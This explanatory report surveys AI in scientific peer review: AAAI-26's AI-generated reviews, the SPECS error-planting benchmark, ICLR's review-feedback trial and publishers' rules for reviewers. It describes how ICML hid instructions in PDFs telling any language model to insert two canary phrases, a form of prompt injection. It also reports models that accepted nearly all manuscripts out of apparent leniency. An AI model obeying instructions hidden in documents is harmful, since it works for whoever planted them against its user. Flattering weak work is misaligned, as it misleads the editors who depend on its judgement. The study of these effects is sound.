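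GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported or mistaken claims, and revised it. The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest.

When all the reviews were finished, a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, scanned them for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities. People read every review it flagged and found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few with possible ethical problems, such as a breach of a software licence. But o4-mini did not receive the papers, so it couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. GPT-5's check of its own draft was the only step that compared every finished review with its paper.

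The organisers found no invented references in a random sample of 100 AI reviews. They ran the 1,356 references through a commercial checking tool and looked up the ten it flagged. All ten works existed, and only one reference had a mistake, which was the wrong conference or journal. Web search probably prevented invented references. The organisers did not check whether the cited papers supported the reviews' criticisms.

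The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, or at most about $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits. A conference could pay that much without a sponsor, though that figure excludes the time of the people who built the system and inspected the output.

### The survey

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each human or AI review they had access to. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The organisers received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On average, respondents rated AI reviews better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

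| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
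| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

A difference of 0.67 is two-thirds of the distance between "neutral" and "agree". The advantages and disadvantages may have the same cause. A review that makes more points has more chances to catch a real error, but also to be wrong or petty.

When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching. However, 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These answers support using AI reviews alongside human ones and are a fairly strong argument against replacing human reviews.

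### Who answered, and what they knew

Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the 22,977 AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents also worked on AI, and 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful. The same survey at a history journal might get very different answers.

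A less obvious problem is that the organisers' overall figures pool responses from authors and committee members, although authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews and only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher judges than committee members, as people with a rejected paper may well be, pooling makes human reviews look worse than they are. Suppose authors gave human reviews an average of −0.2 and AI reviews 0.4, while committee members gave them 0.5 and 0.8. The AI's lead would be 0.6 among authors and 0.3 among committee members, but 0.64 in the pooled figures.

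So the 0.67 for technical errors may be too high. Pooling alone is unlikely to explain the preference for AI reviews. Authors rated AI reviews as more thorough than human reviews, whether the conference had accepted or rejected their paper. Committee members favoured the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. Some may have rated it generously because it exceeded their expectations of AI, as 55.6% said it did, and others may have marked it down on principle. The AI review had an advantage with authors because it had not given their paper a low score. A fairer test would ask experts to rate the reviews without seeing the scores or knowing who wrote them.

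### Nitpicking and missed novelty

The organisers also used GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to sort 320 usable written comments into themes. People most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into specific suggestions for revision. The most common complaint was that the reviews assessed a paper's novelty and importance badly. Other complaints were that they focused on trivial faults, were too long, misread the paper or showed a shallow understanding of its field.

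The system's design may have contributed to the trouble with novelty. GPT-5's training text ended in September 2024, almost a year before the reviews, so the model depended on web search for anything newer. Its instructions limited the search to published work from leading venues and excluded preprints. In AI research, a new idea often appears as a preprint months before a conference publishes it, so the system could have called an idea new when most specialists had already read about it in a preprint. The rule does stop a review from faulting authors for ignoring work that no referee has checked.

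An author can skim a long AI review and use the good suggestions, but a senior committee member with a batch of papers has to work out which of the listed faults are serious, and the AI reviews were poor at indicating this. Biswas and colleagues think a length limit would be easy to impose. But a shorter review will be better only if the system keeps the important points, and it was bad at ranking points by importance.

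When a single AI reviews every paper, any bias it had against a method would affect every paper that used that method. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) leaves it to senior committee members to look for such bias in the reviews they handled. But each member saw only a small share of the reviews, too few to reveal a slight bias against one topic or style of English.

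Authors can also mislead AI reviewers, which is one reason the organisers have kept their exact prompts secret.

### The SPECS test

The survey can't show what share of a paper's errors the AI reviews found, so the organisers built a benchmark to measure this. They named it SPECS, after the five stages of their system (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance). Like FLAWS, it consists of papers with planted errors, but it also covers non-technical errors and lets the AI system write an ordinary review.

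The team had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, introducing one flaw at a time, to produce 783 altered papers. The full system and a simpler, single-prompt version each reviewed all of them. A language model then judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw, quoting the passage that did so.

| Kind of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
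|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system found 500 of the errors and the single prompt found 336, a difference far too large to be chance. Errors of significance were the hardest for both, which fits the complaints about novelty. The full system's significance stage found 53% of these errors, but only 45% reached the final review, so the system must have dropped some when it wrote up its findings.

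Many of the planted errors were not worth finding. Two people independently examined a random sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were flaws a referee should catch and nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed on the other four. Both judged only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors to be flaws a referee should catch.

If the same share held for the whole set, about 490 of the 783 errors would be real flaws and about 290 would be trivial or doubtful. The 500 errors the system found could then include anywhere from 42% to all of the real flaws. The true figure is probably in between, but it can't be determined from the headline rate of 64%. A good referee would also ignore the trivial changes, and SPECS would count each of those as a miss.

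Using a language model as the judge seems to have done little harm, since two more people checked 40 of its decisions and agreed with all but one. The overlap between the test and the system is more worrying. The organisers planted errors in the same five categories that their system checks one by one, which gives it an advantage over a single prompt that names none of them. The errors were also generated by one OpenAI model and detected by another, and the two may classify similar things as flaws. The original papers were online, so the system's web search could in principle have found the unaltered versions.

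The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody counted false alarms. SPECS measures only sensitivity, so a review that lists 25 faults, 20 of them mistaken, scores the same as one that lists five if both include the planted error. Survey respondents thought AI reviews made more technical errors than human reviews, which suggests that false alarms were a real problem. To measure the rate, experts would have to check each criticism in a sample of AI reviews against the paper.

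GPT-5 was OpenAI's most capable model when the trial began, and the company has since released better ones. A current system would probably find more of the planted errors, but it would not necessarily be better at leaving out trivial points.

### Whether decisions improved

The trial can't show whether AI reviews led to better decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group. Of the committee members who answered the survey question, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

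The 13.8% figure is weak evidence about the people with the most influence. About 91% of the committee's responses on AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who saw the AI review only after writing their own. Senior members, who read it before deciding which papers to recommend for Phase 2, gave 117 responses, and area chairs gave 12. AI reviews could therefore have affected many Phase 1 rejections without changing the survey results much.

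For those rejections, authors received the AI review together with the decision, so they had no chance to reply first. If the review contained a false but convincing criticism, only the senior member and the area chair could catch it before the decision. In Phase 2, authors could rebut the AI review, and reviewers could report problems with it to the organisers, who could regenerate or remove it.

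When asked who is responsible for a wrong or harmful AI review, AAAI says that humans make all the decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. This covers insulting reviews better than mistaken ones, because nobody was specifically assigned to check the AI review's technical claims, and a senior member with many papers to handle is unlikely to rework a proof to verify the AI's assessment.

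AAAI is repeating the trial for its 2027 conference with a revised system. It again says that only humans will make decisions, and it has limited each author to ten submissions. It again planned an AI review for every main-track paper, so the new round will have no comparison group either. AAAI (2026) confirms that authors still cannot respond before a Phase 1 rejection.

A better test would give AI reviews to a random half of the papers. The organisers could then have two committees judge some papers in each half, as NeurIPS did in 2014, and see whether the committees disagreed less often on papers with AI reviews. Less disagreement would not be conclusive, because two committees that read the same AI review might make the same mistake. The organisers would also need independent experts to judge whether the accepted papers were sounder.

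### The randomised trial at ICLR

ICLR had already run a randomised trial of a more modest use of AI for its 2025 conference, in which the system commented on human reviews rather than reviewing papers itself. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to catch vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. For example, when one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, the system pointed out that the paper had a table of results for one version of Llama. The reviewer then asked about a newer version.

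Five calls to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the comments. Two drafted suggestions separately, and the other three merged them, removed wrong or petty ones, and formatted the result. The comments then had to pass four automated tests, which checked, among other things, that they were constructive and did more than repeat the review. The reviewer received the comments about an hour after submitting the review and could ignore them. Authors and other reviewers never saw them.

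The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which the system would comment on none, half or all of the reviews. Of 44,831 reviews, 22,467 were selected for comments and 18,946 received them. Most of the other 3,521 selected reviews were already good enough.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that needed no comments. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews, so the comments still had a large effect for optional advice, raising the rate by 13 percentage points or slightly more.

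The effect on the text was smaller. Being selected for comments made a review about 14 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions. Reviewers adopted about 18% of all suggestions, as counted by the same Claude model that had written them.

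Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers who had been selected for comments, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, though longer replies can also mean there was more to argue about. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

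Because assignment was random, the comments must have caused the extra revisions. No conclusion from the AAAI trial is as firm. The system could also do less harm, because it was not supposed to add new criticisms and its output went to a reviewer rather than directly to the authors. For the same reasons, it could not help much if all of a paper's reviewers had missed a serious error. AAAI's system could have caught the error, but it also risked reporting errors that did not exist.

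### How the reviewers took it

Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers about ICLR's comments and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, respondents rated the comments an average of 4.51 for relevance, 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive. Only the relevance score differed significantly from neutral, and even that is weak evidence because the survey asked ten questions of only 51 people.

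The interviews explain the lukewarm scores. Several reviewers said the comments had made their reviews clearer or more polite, but did not consider the comments useful. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers see their real work as judging a paper, and the system helped only with the wording. One interviewee called the comments "very generic, nothing valuable". Another disliked receiving criticism of a review he had already finished.

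The survey sample was small and probably more cooperative than most. Of the respondents, 56.9% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. More than half of all respondents were at bachelor's or master's level, and nearly nine in ten were men.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have had less to fix, or trusted their own judgement too much. If they were overconfident, comments like these will mainly improve the reviews of beginners, whom conferences now need in large numbers.

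## Rules on AI use by peer reviewers

AAAI gave every paper an AI review but barred its human reviewers from using AI to generate the content of their own reports. Most journals and funders have no AI reviewer, so their rules concern what human reviewers may do with a chatbot. These rules are fairly new. In *AI in Peer Review*, Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues cite a study from early 2024 in which only two of the ten largest commercial publishers, Elsevier and Taylor & Francis, had a specific rule for reviewers, and both banned AI tools. Many more publishers now have a rule, but they disagree about what to allow.

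### What reviewers may do

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* forbid reviewers to use AI at all. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) defend this policy in a November editorial. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposes a similar ban on the scientists who review its grant applications (*The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). These reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, and NIH may make exceptions for technology needed for accessibility.

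Other publishers let reviewers use AI to help with the wording of a review. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* allow this, as do the *Ethical policies for reviewers* of the physics publisher IOP Publishing, which also let reviewers use AI to translate a finished report into English. The American Astronomical Society's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* go a little further, giving checking an author's source code as an example of acceptable use.

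The open-access publisher Frontiers has built its own AI assistant for reviewers and explains the conditions of use in its *AIRA Review Guide*. Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview, a website where people post reviews of preprints, updated its rules in October 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered its 2026 reviewers two policies, one strict and one permissive.

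| Body | Help with the wording of a review | Showing the manuscript to an AI tool | What the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCI | No | No | Confidentiality and the reviewer's own judgement |
| NIH | No | No | Confidentiality |
| ICML, Policy A | Only ordinary spelling and grammar checkers | No | The reviewer's judgement and authors' wishes |
| Elsevier | Yes, in a private tool | No | Confidentiality and the reviewer's judgement |
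| IOP Publishing | Yes, including translation | No | Confidentiality and the reviewer's judgement |
| AAS Journals | Yes | Apparently, if the tool cannot train on it | Confidentiality and the reviewer's judgement |
| ICML, Policy B | Yes | Yes, in a tool that meets privacy conditions | The reviewer's judgement |
| Frontiers | No pasting of AI text | Only in Frontiers' own tool | Confidentiality and a named person's responsibility |
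| PREreview | Yes, declared if it covers the whole review | Never the whole preprint | A named person's responsibility |

### Confidentiality and private models

Peer reviewers agree to keep the unpublished work they read confidential. NIH objects to AI tools because they offer no guarantee of "where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used in the future". If a reviewer pastes a grant application into a public chatbot, the company may store the text and train a later model on it.

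Jackson and colleagues cite two recent disputes to explain the unease. A computational biologist who had used Claude for years in his research on a group of enzymes questioned the basis of Anthropic's discovery of related enzymes. A mathematician working on the Navier-Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work in its claimed solution. Both companies deny it. Neither dispute involved peer review, so they are evidence of distrust, not of leaked manuscripts.

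Using a private or local model seems to address the confidentiality objection. Elsevier defines a private tool as one that does not retain, reuse, share or learn from what a user submits. A local model runs on the reviewer's own computer, so the manuscript does not have to leave it.

JCI replies that even then the manuscript could influence the output when the reviewer later uses the tool for their own research, and reviewers must not use unpublished work in that way. The journal also cannot verify which kind of model a reviewer has used.

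Whether a manuscript can influence an AI tool's later answers depends on how the reviewer has set up the tool. Only further training changes a language model's weights, so a local model that saves nothing will answer later questions as if it had never received the manuscript. The risk is real if the tool keeps old conversations or searches a folder that still contains the manuscript. The reviewer will remember the paper in any case, and journals have always had to trust reviewers not to exploit that.

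Verification is a better argument, but it also applies to the ban, since JCI cannot see whether a reviewer has used ChatGPT. ICML's organisers conceded in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) that they could not realistically enforce the use of private tools and would trust reviewers, much as they already trusted them to keep papers confidential.

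Hoch (2025) argues in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that publishers can explore AI in-house while restricting reviewers' use of it because a journal that supplies the tool knows where the manuscript goes. JCI checks the images in some manuscripts with software from Proofig AI. The journal has accepted an assurance that the data stay private, though Jackson and colleagues admit that the same questions of trust arise.

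Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to ban public chatbots but a weak reason to ban a well-run private model. Elsevier nevertheless bars reviewers from pasting any part of a manuscript into any AI tool, including private ones (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). An earlier version of its policy, reproduced on a Philippine journal's page, OMSC's *AI Policy for Reviewers*, also barred reviewers from uploading their own reports to improve the language, because the reports might contain confidential information.

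That concern persists. A useful review contains many details from the manuscript, such as "the effect disappears when the two oldest patients are left out". Under the current rule, a reviewer would have to remove that sentence before asking AI for help with the wording. The remaining comments are likely to be general ones, which need the least help.

Confidentiality hardly matters at PREreview, because preprints are already public. Sansing objects to feeding a whole preprint to a model because the text may end up in training data without the author's consent or any credit. ICML also treated consent as separate from confidentiality, and let authors insist on reviewers who would not use AI.

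### Judgement and responsibility

Jackson and colleagues write that perhaps their most important reason for the ban is that they are asking for the reviewer's opinion. The editors could generate an AI review themselves if they wanted one. They also don't want reviewers to use AI to comment on parts of a study outside their expertise. This argument would still hold if every AI tool were perfectly secure.

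ICML's Policy B was meant to protect the reviewer's own opinion without banning AI. Reviewers could ask a model to explain a concept or find related work, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. The organisers recommended that reviewers read the paper with the model's help, then write down their judgement and the three main reasons for it without the model, and return to the model only to polish the text. The order matters because of automation bias, since a reviewer who has already decided what is wrong with a paper is less likely to adopt a machine's list of faults.

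Frontiers lets its reviewers ask the AI assistant to summarise the manuscript and find gaps in it, and the tool includes ready-made questions for probing the study. Reviewers must still read the whole paper, check the assistant's output, and base their recommendation on their own knowledge. Some uses that Frontiers allows would have broken even ICML's permissive policy.

All these publishers hold reviewers responsible for what they submit, but few tell readers who the reviewers are. IOP keeps reviewers' names confidential, so only its editors can hold them to account. Frontiers publishes the names of reviewers who endorse a paper. Pietro Ghezzi, one of its chief editors, explains in *Inside peer review* (2026) that this makes them "answerable for the judgment they made". Frontiers does not name reviewers who decline to endorse a paper, so if one of them adopts a false criticism generated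 by AI and the editor rejects the paper because of it, readers will not learn that reviewer's name.

On PREreview, a review whose author declares substantial AI use is labelled "AI-supported review" near the top, and PREreview does not add it to the author's record on ORCID, a registry that links researchers to their work. Undeclared use breaks PREreview's code of conduct. The label gives readers useful information, but reviewers who declare substantial AI use lose credit for the review, while those who hide it keep the credit unless PREreview finds out. PREreview looks for warning signs, such as one person posting several long reviews with the same structure in a short time.

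### How many reviewers use AI

In a Frontiers survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025, 53% of reviewers said they used AI tools, according to *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). Briefly, summarising *Nature*'s report on the results in *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, adds in the headline that this use is "often against guidance".

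The 53% of reviewers who used AI did not necessarily break a rule, because the figure covers journals with different rules. Using AI to correct the grammar of a report, for example, breaks JCI's rule but not Elsevier's. According to TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*, 59% of the reviewers who used AI had it help write the report. That is about 31% of all reviewers. News Ghana reports that only about 19% used AI to assess methods, statistics or experimental design.

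Frontiers has an interest in these results because it offers reviewers an AI tool and argues that secure, well-governed tools work better than blanket bans. High reported use makes such bans look futile. People who use AI may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it. In a 2025 survey of physical scientists, IOP Publishing (2025) found that 32% used generative AI when reviewing, and it cites 12% from a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley. The surveys covered different people at different times, so comparing them cannot show how fast use is growing.

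NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) compares the Frontiers result with 24% in 2024. This comparison is probably based on a misreading, because Briefly and TecnoAndroid both describe nearly a quarter as the share whose AI use had increased, not the share who used AI the year before.

NISO reports that 77% of researchers in China use AI for peer review, compared with 31% in North America. Part of the reason may be that reviewers use AI to help with their English. If so, a ban on using AI to polish reviews burdens some reviewers much more than others.

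Many researchers dislike reviewers using AI on their manuscripts. In IOP's survey of physical scientists, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their manuscript, and 42% if the reviewer used it only to improve the report. News Ghana repeats these figures alongside the Frontiers results without naming their source.

### How ICML enforced its ban

ICML chose two policies because its reviewers were divided. In an anonymous survey with 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. With so few replies, each figure could be off by about 11 percentage points. Asked as authors, about half the respondents said they would require their reviewers not to use AI. Any reviewer who required this for their own paper had to accept the same restriction when reviewing.

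The organisers then tested whether reviewers kept to Policy A, using a method described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text to the PDF, invisible to human readers, instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer, the phrases would probably appear in the submitted review.

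The method found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. None of these reviewers had strongly preferred the permissive policy. Only reviews under Policy A counted, so the share of Policy A reviews it found must have been higher than 1%. If half of all reviews were under Policy A, for example, that share would be about 2%.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without further review. ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the people caught were reviewing in that role. The rejections also affected their co-authors, who may have known nothing about what the reviewer had done. Other authors had to wait while area chairs looked for replacement reviewers.

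The evidence was unusually strong. The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, and a person read every flagged review to check that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues later put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. But the phrases showed only that a model had contributed text, not how much of the judgement was the reviewer's own. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

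The test also missed some reviewers who used AI. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials, and a reviewer who rewrote the model's answer could easily lose the phrases. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so anyone who had heard of it could look for the hidden text. It will stop working if developers train their models to ignore instructions buried in documents, which they have good reason to do.

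### Why a detector proves little

Most journals have no hidden phrases to look for, so they would have to judge from a review's style whether a chatbot wrote it. Many rules now let reviewers polish their reviews with AI, and IOP Publishing (2025) acknowledges that a polished review is often hard to tell from one written by a chatbot.

Suppose a journal allows reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to have AI write them. Of the 1,000 reviews it receives, reviewers wrote 650 without AI, polished 300 with it, and had it write the other 50. Even a perfect detector of AI wording would flag 350 reviews, of which only 50, or one in seven, would break the rule, because the polished reviews also contain AI wording.

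Under a complete ban, any AI-generated wording in a review is a violation, but a detector's mistakes matter more. If 100 of 1,000 reviewers used AI, and a detector correctly flagged 80 of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the other 900, 18 of the 98 flagged reviewers would not have used AI. That might be accurate enough to estimate how common AI use is, but not to punish individual reviewers.

People may be no better than detection software at recognising AI-written reviews. In IOP's 2025 survey, 72% of respondents thought they could recognise an AI-written review of their own paper, but News Ghana says this confidence may be misplaced. An editor who pastes a review into an online detector may also disclose confidential details from the manuscript, which the rule was meant to prevent.

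Identical reports look like stronger evidence of AI use, but chatbots usually vary their wording from one answer to the next, so word-for-word copies could also mean that one person was reviewing under two names. IOP compared about 500,000 reviews from 2020 to 2025 and found 89 exact duplicates and just under 2,500 with at least 60% overlap, according to Dase and colleagues. Giovanni Tripepi, an Italian epidemiologist, told TecnoAndroid that he and a colleague had received two identical reviews of one paper, and he concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI. The editor discarded the reviews and looked for new reviewers, which was the right decision under either explanation.

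### Prohibition or supervised use

The best argument for prohibition is that journals ask several reviewers in order to get several opinions, and reviewers who rely on the same chatbot may not provide them. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw, both will miss it 16% of the time. If both instead accept the assessment of a chatbot that misses the flaw 40% of the time, both will miss it 40% of the time. Supervising each reviewer separately would not reveal this, because each report may look reasonable alone. AI reviews may also favour conventional work, a risk that two Harvard researchers raise in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*.

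A ban is also simple, because reviewers need not work out whether reorganising a paragraph counts as polishing, or whether a summary has begun to shape their opinion. But it mostly restrains people who would have been careful anyway. It could also drive some reviewers away, since about 40% of respondents to ICML's surveys said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

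Supporters of supervised use point out that many reviewers already use AI. A reviewer who secretly pastes a manuscript into a free chatbot creates the confidentiality risk that the ban was meant to prevent, and the editor doesn't know to treat the report with caution. An approved tool keeps the manuscript within the publisher's control and makes it easier for reviewers to admit to using AI. Dase and colleagues, who do not share Frontiers' commercial interest, also recommend tools that journals control. AI reviews can also be good. In the Harvard study, three former journal editors preferred them to human reviews in 87% of comparisons, though they judged only ten pairs.

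Supervision is the weak point of Frontiers' policy. Reviewers must reach their own conclusions, and editors watch for misuse, but an editor who receives a sensible report cannot tell whether the reviewer thought of the criticisms or paraphrased them from the AI assistant. Dase and colleagues describe a proposal that would help by requiring reviewers to tie each substantive criticism to a specific section of the manuscript. An editor can then check whether the criticism fits the passage without knowing whether the reviewer or an AI first suggested it.

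ICML applied a similar principle under both of its policies. Invented content in a review was a violation whichever tools the reviewer had used, and a poor review could bring a penalty. Journals that cannot reliably detect AI would do better to enforce rules of this kind, because an editor can prove from the report that a reviewer has failed at the job by citing a paper that doesn't exist or criticising an experiment that isn't in the manuscript. Funders that handle especially sensitive applications have more reason to keep a ban, at least until they can offer reviewers a secure tool.

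None of this settles whether reviewers judge papers better with or without AI. ICML's rules allowed it to randomly assign some willing reviewers to either policy and compare the results, which would be more useful than another survey of how many people use chatbots.

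## Proposals for dividing the work between people and AI

Journals, conferences and review organisations have to decide how much of the checking and judging people should do, as well as what individual reviewers may do with chatbots. There are four main proposals for dividing the work. In the first, AI does only the clerical work. In the second, it gives a labelled second opinion, and in the third, it does most of the work while people audit it. The fourth is to build public infrastructure, with open indexes, logs and audits that let anyone find a mistake later. Its supporters care less about who checks each output. A journal could combine several of these proposals, but they compete for the same money and the same reviewers' time.

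### People judge and AI does the clerical work

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes a division of peer review in which AI openly checks the statistics, code, references and formal requirements, while a human reviewer whose name the editor knows evaluates the central argument and takes responsibility for the recommendation. The editor can test whether the reviewer did the work by asking for an explanation, though this works better in conversation than by email, where a chatbot could write the explanation.

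Domingo (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Lifecycle of Scientific Manuscripts*, proposes nearly the same split and adds checking for plagiarism and manipulated images to the AI's tasks. He cites research in which automated tools detected inconsistent p-values and mathematical errors in biomedical papers with over 90% accuracy. The tools did less well in fields that use unusual statistics or qualitative methods.

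Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make the best case for keeping AI away from judgement, although they don't propose this exact division. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, sorted scientists' published hopes for AI into four roles, two of which concern the literature. The Oracle reads and summarises papers, and the Arbiter judges manuscripts quickly and supposedly without favouritism.

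Messeri and Crockett warn that people who trust AI tools are prone to three illusions. Someone with an illusion of explanatory depth believes they understand a subject better than they do. For example, a doctor who has read a fluent summary of ten vinegar trials may think she knows why the results differ, but be unable to explain it to a colleague. Scientists with an illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI can help to test. An illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although its output reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

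Messeri and Crockett argue that more accurate models would not prevent illusions of understanding, because a correct summary can leave a reader just as overconfident as a wrong one. But they don't want to ban AI from research, and they suggest the risk may be low for routine tasks and for work a researcher could have done unaided. Their experimental evidence comes from other settings. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI help.

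Other critics object on principle. *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that scientists who see their work as a vocation cannot delegate judgement to machines. Carl Bergstrom, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Washington, rejects a common compromise in which the reviewer takes superficial notes and a language model turns them into a report. He said this "falls far, far short of writing an adequate peer review" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). One reason to agree is that reviewers often discover a criticism is wrong while writing it out.

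Some evidence also suggests that language models are too lenient to be referees. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma calls these rates absurdly high, since the conference accepted less than 25% of its submissions. As an explanation, he points to training in which people mark the answers they prefer, and he reports that the models strongly favoured values such as benevolence and tolerance. Those values are pleasant in a chatbot, but they can be a problem in a referee, who often has to recommend rejection.

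The comparison with 25% is unfair to the two better models, o3 and GPT-5. In the abstract of the underlying study, *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) give a human benchmark of about 67% for the same manuscripts and report that both models came close to it. The result still counts heavily against the other four models, which are all now old. Accepting the right number of papers also doesn't show that a model chose the right ones.

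The proposal to give AI the clerical work is weakest where checking a paper also requires judgment. Software can recalculate a p-value, but someone has to know the study's design to tell whether the researchers used the right test. The AI checkers that found many errors in published papers were much worse at identifying which errors mattered.

Limiting AI to clerical work also leaves people with the hardest part of every review. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether a journal would still need several reviewers if a machine verified the details and one expert judged significance and fairness. Dropping the others would save a lot of labour, but it would be risky. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a single reviewer's opinion is a poor guide to what others would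 think.

### A labelled second opinion

One proposal is to add a clearly labelled AI review to the usual human reviews, as AAAI-26 did. The best support comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, made by either the journals' referees or AI, of 82 papers. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

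GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined the correctness, significance and supporting evidence of criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. It made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, but its correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review.

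The scoring probably favoured the AI reviewers. They were told to make no more than five criticisms per paper and to quote evidence for each, while the human reviews contained an average of 8.8 criticisms and as many as 72. A referee who added a list of typos would lower their average score. The 26% is more useful to an editor than the comparison of scores, because it suggests an AI review can add something even when the human reviews are good.

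Other tests have gone badly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had supplied. When the researchers supplied the figures, the scores rose slightly and the models detected fewer errors. In the more favourable study, the models could search supplementary files and code, so the value of a second opinion may depend heavily on how the journal sets up the system.

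AAAI showed human reviewers the AI review only after they had submitted their own. Screening for systematic reviews can also put the human decision first. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers compared their own decisions with those of language models and re-examined the disagreements. They found mistakes of their own that could have made the review miss relevant evidence. They recommend using models to challenge human decisions, but acknowledge that the effect still needs a quantitative study.

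EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, is trying a more cautious version in 2026. Authors who opt in see the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in the decision. The study, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews by different AI tools. It could estimate how often AI criticisms are wrong, which the AAAI-26 trial did not measure.

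The main drawback is that a second opinion adds work. At about four criticisms per AI review, a journal with 1,000 manuscripts would give its authors and editors about 4,000 more points to consider. If the AI review conflicts with the human ones, somebody also has to find out which is right.

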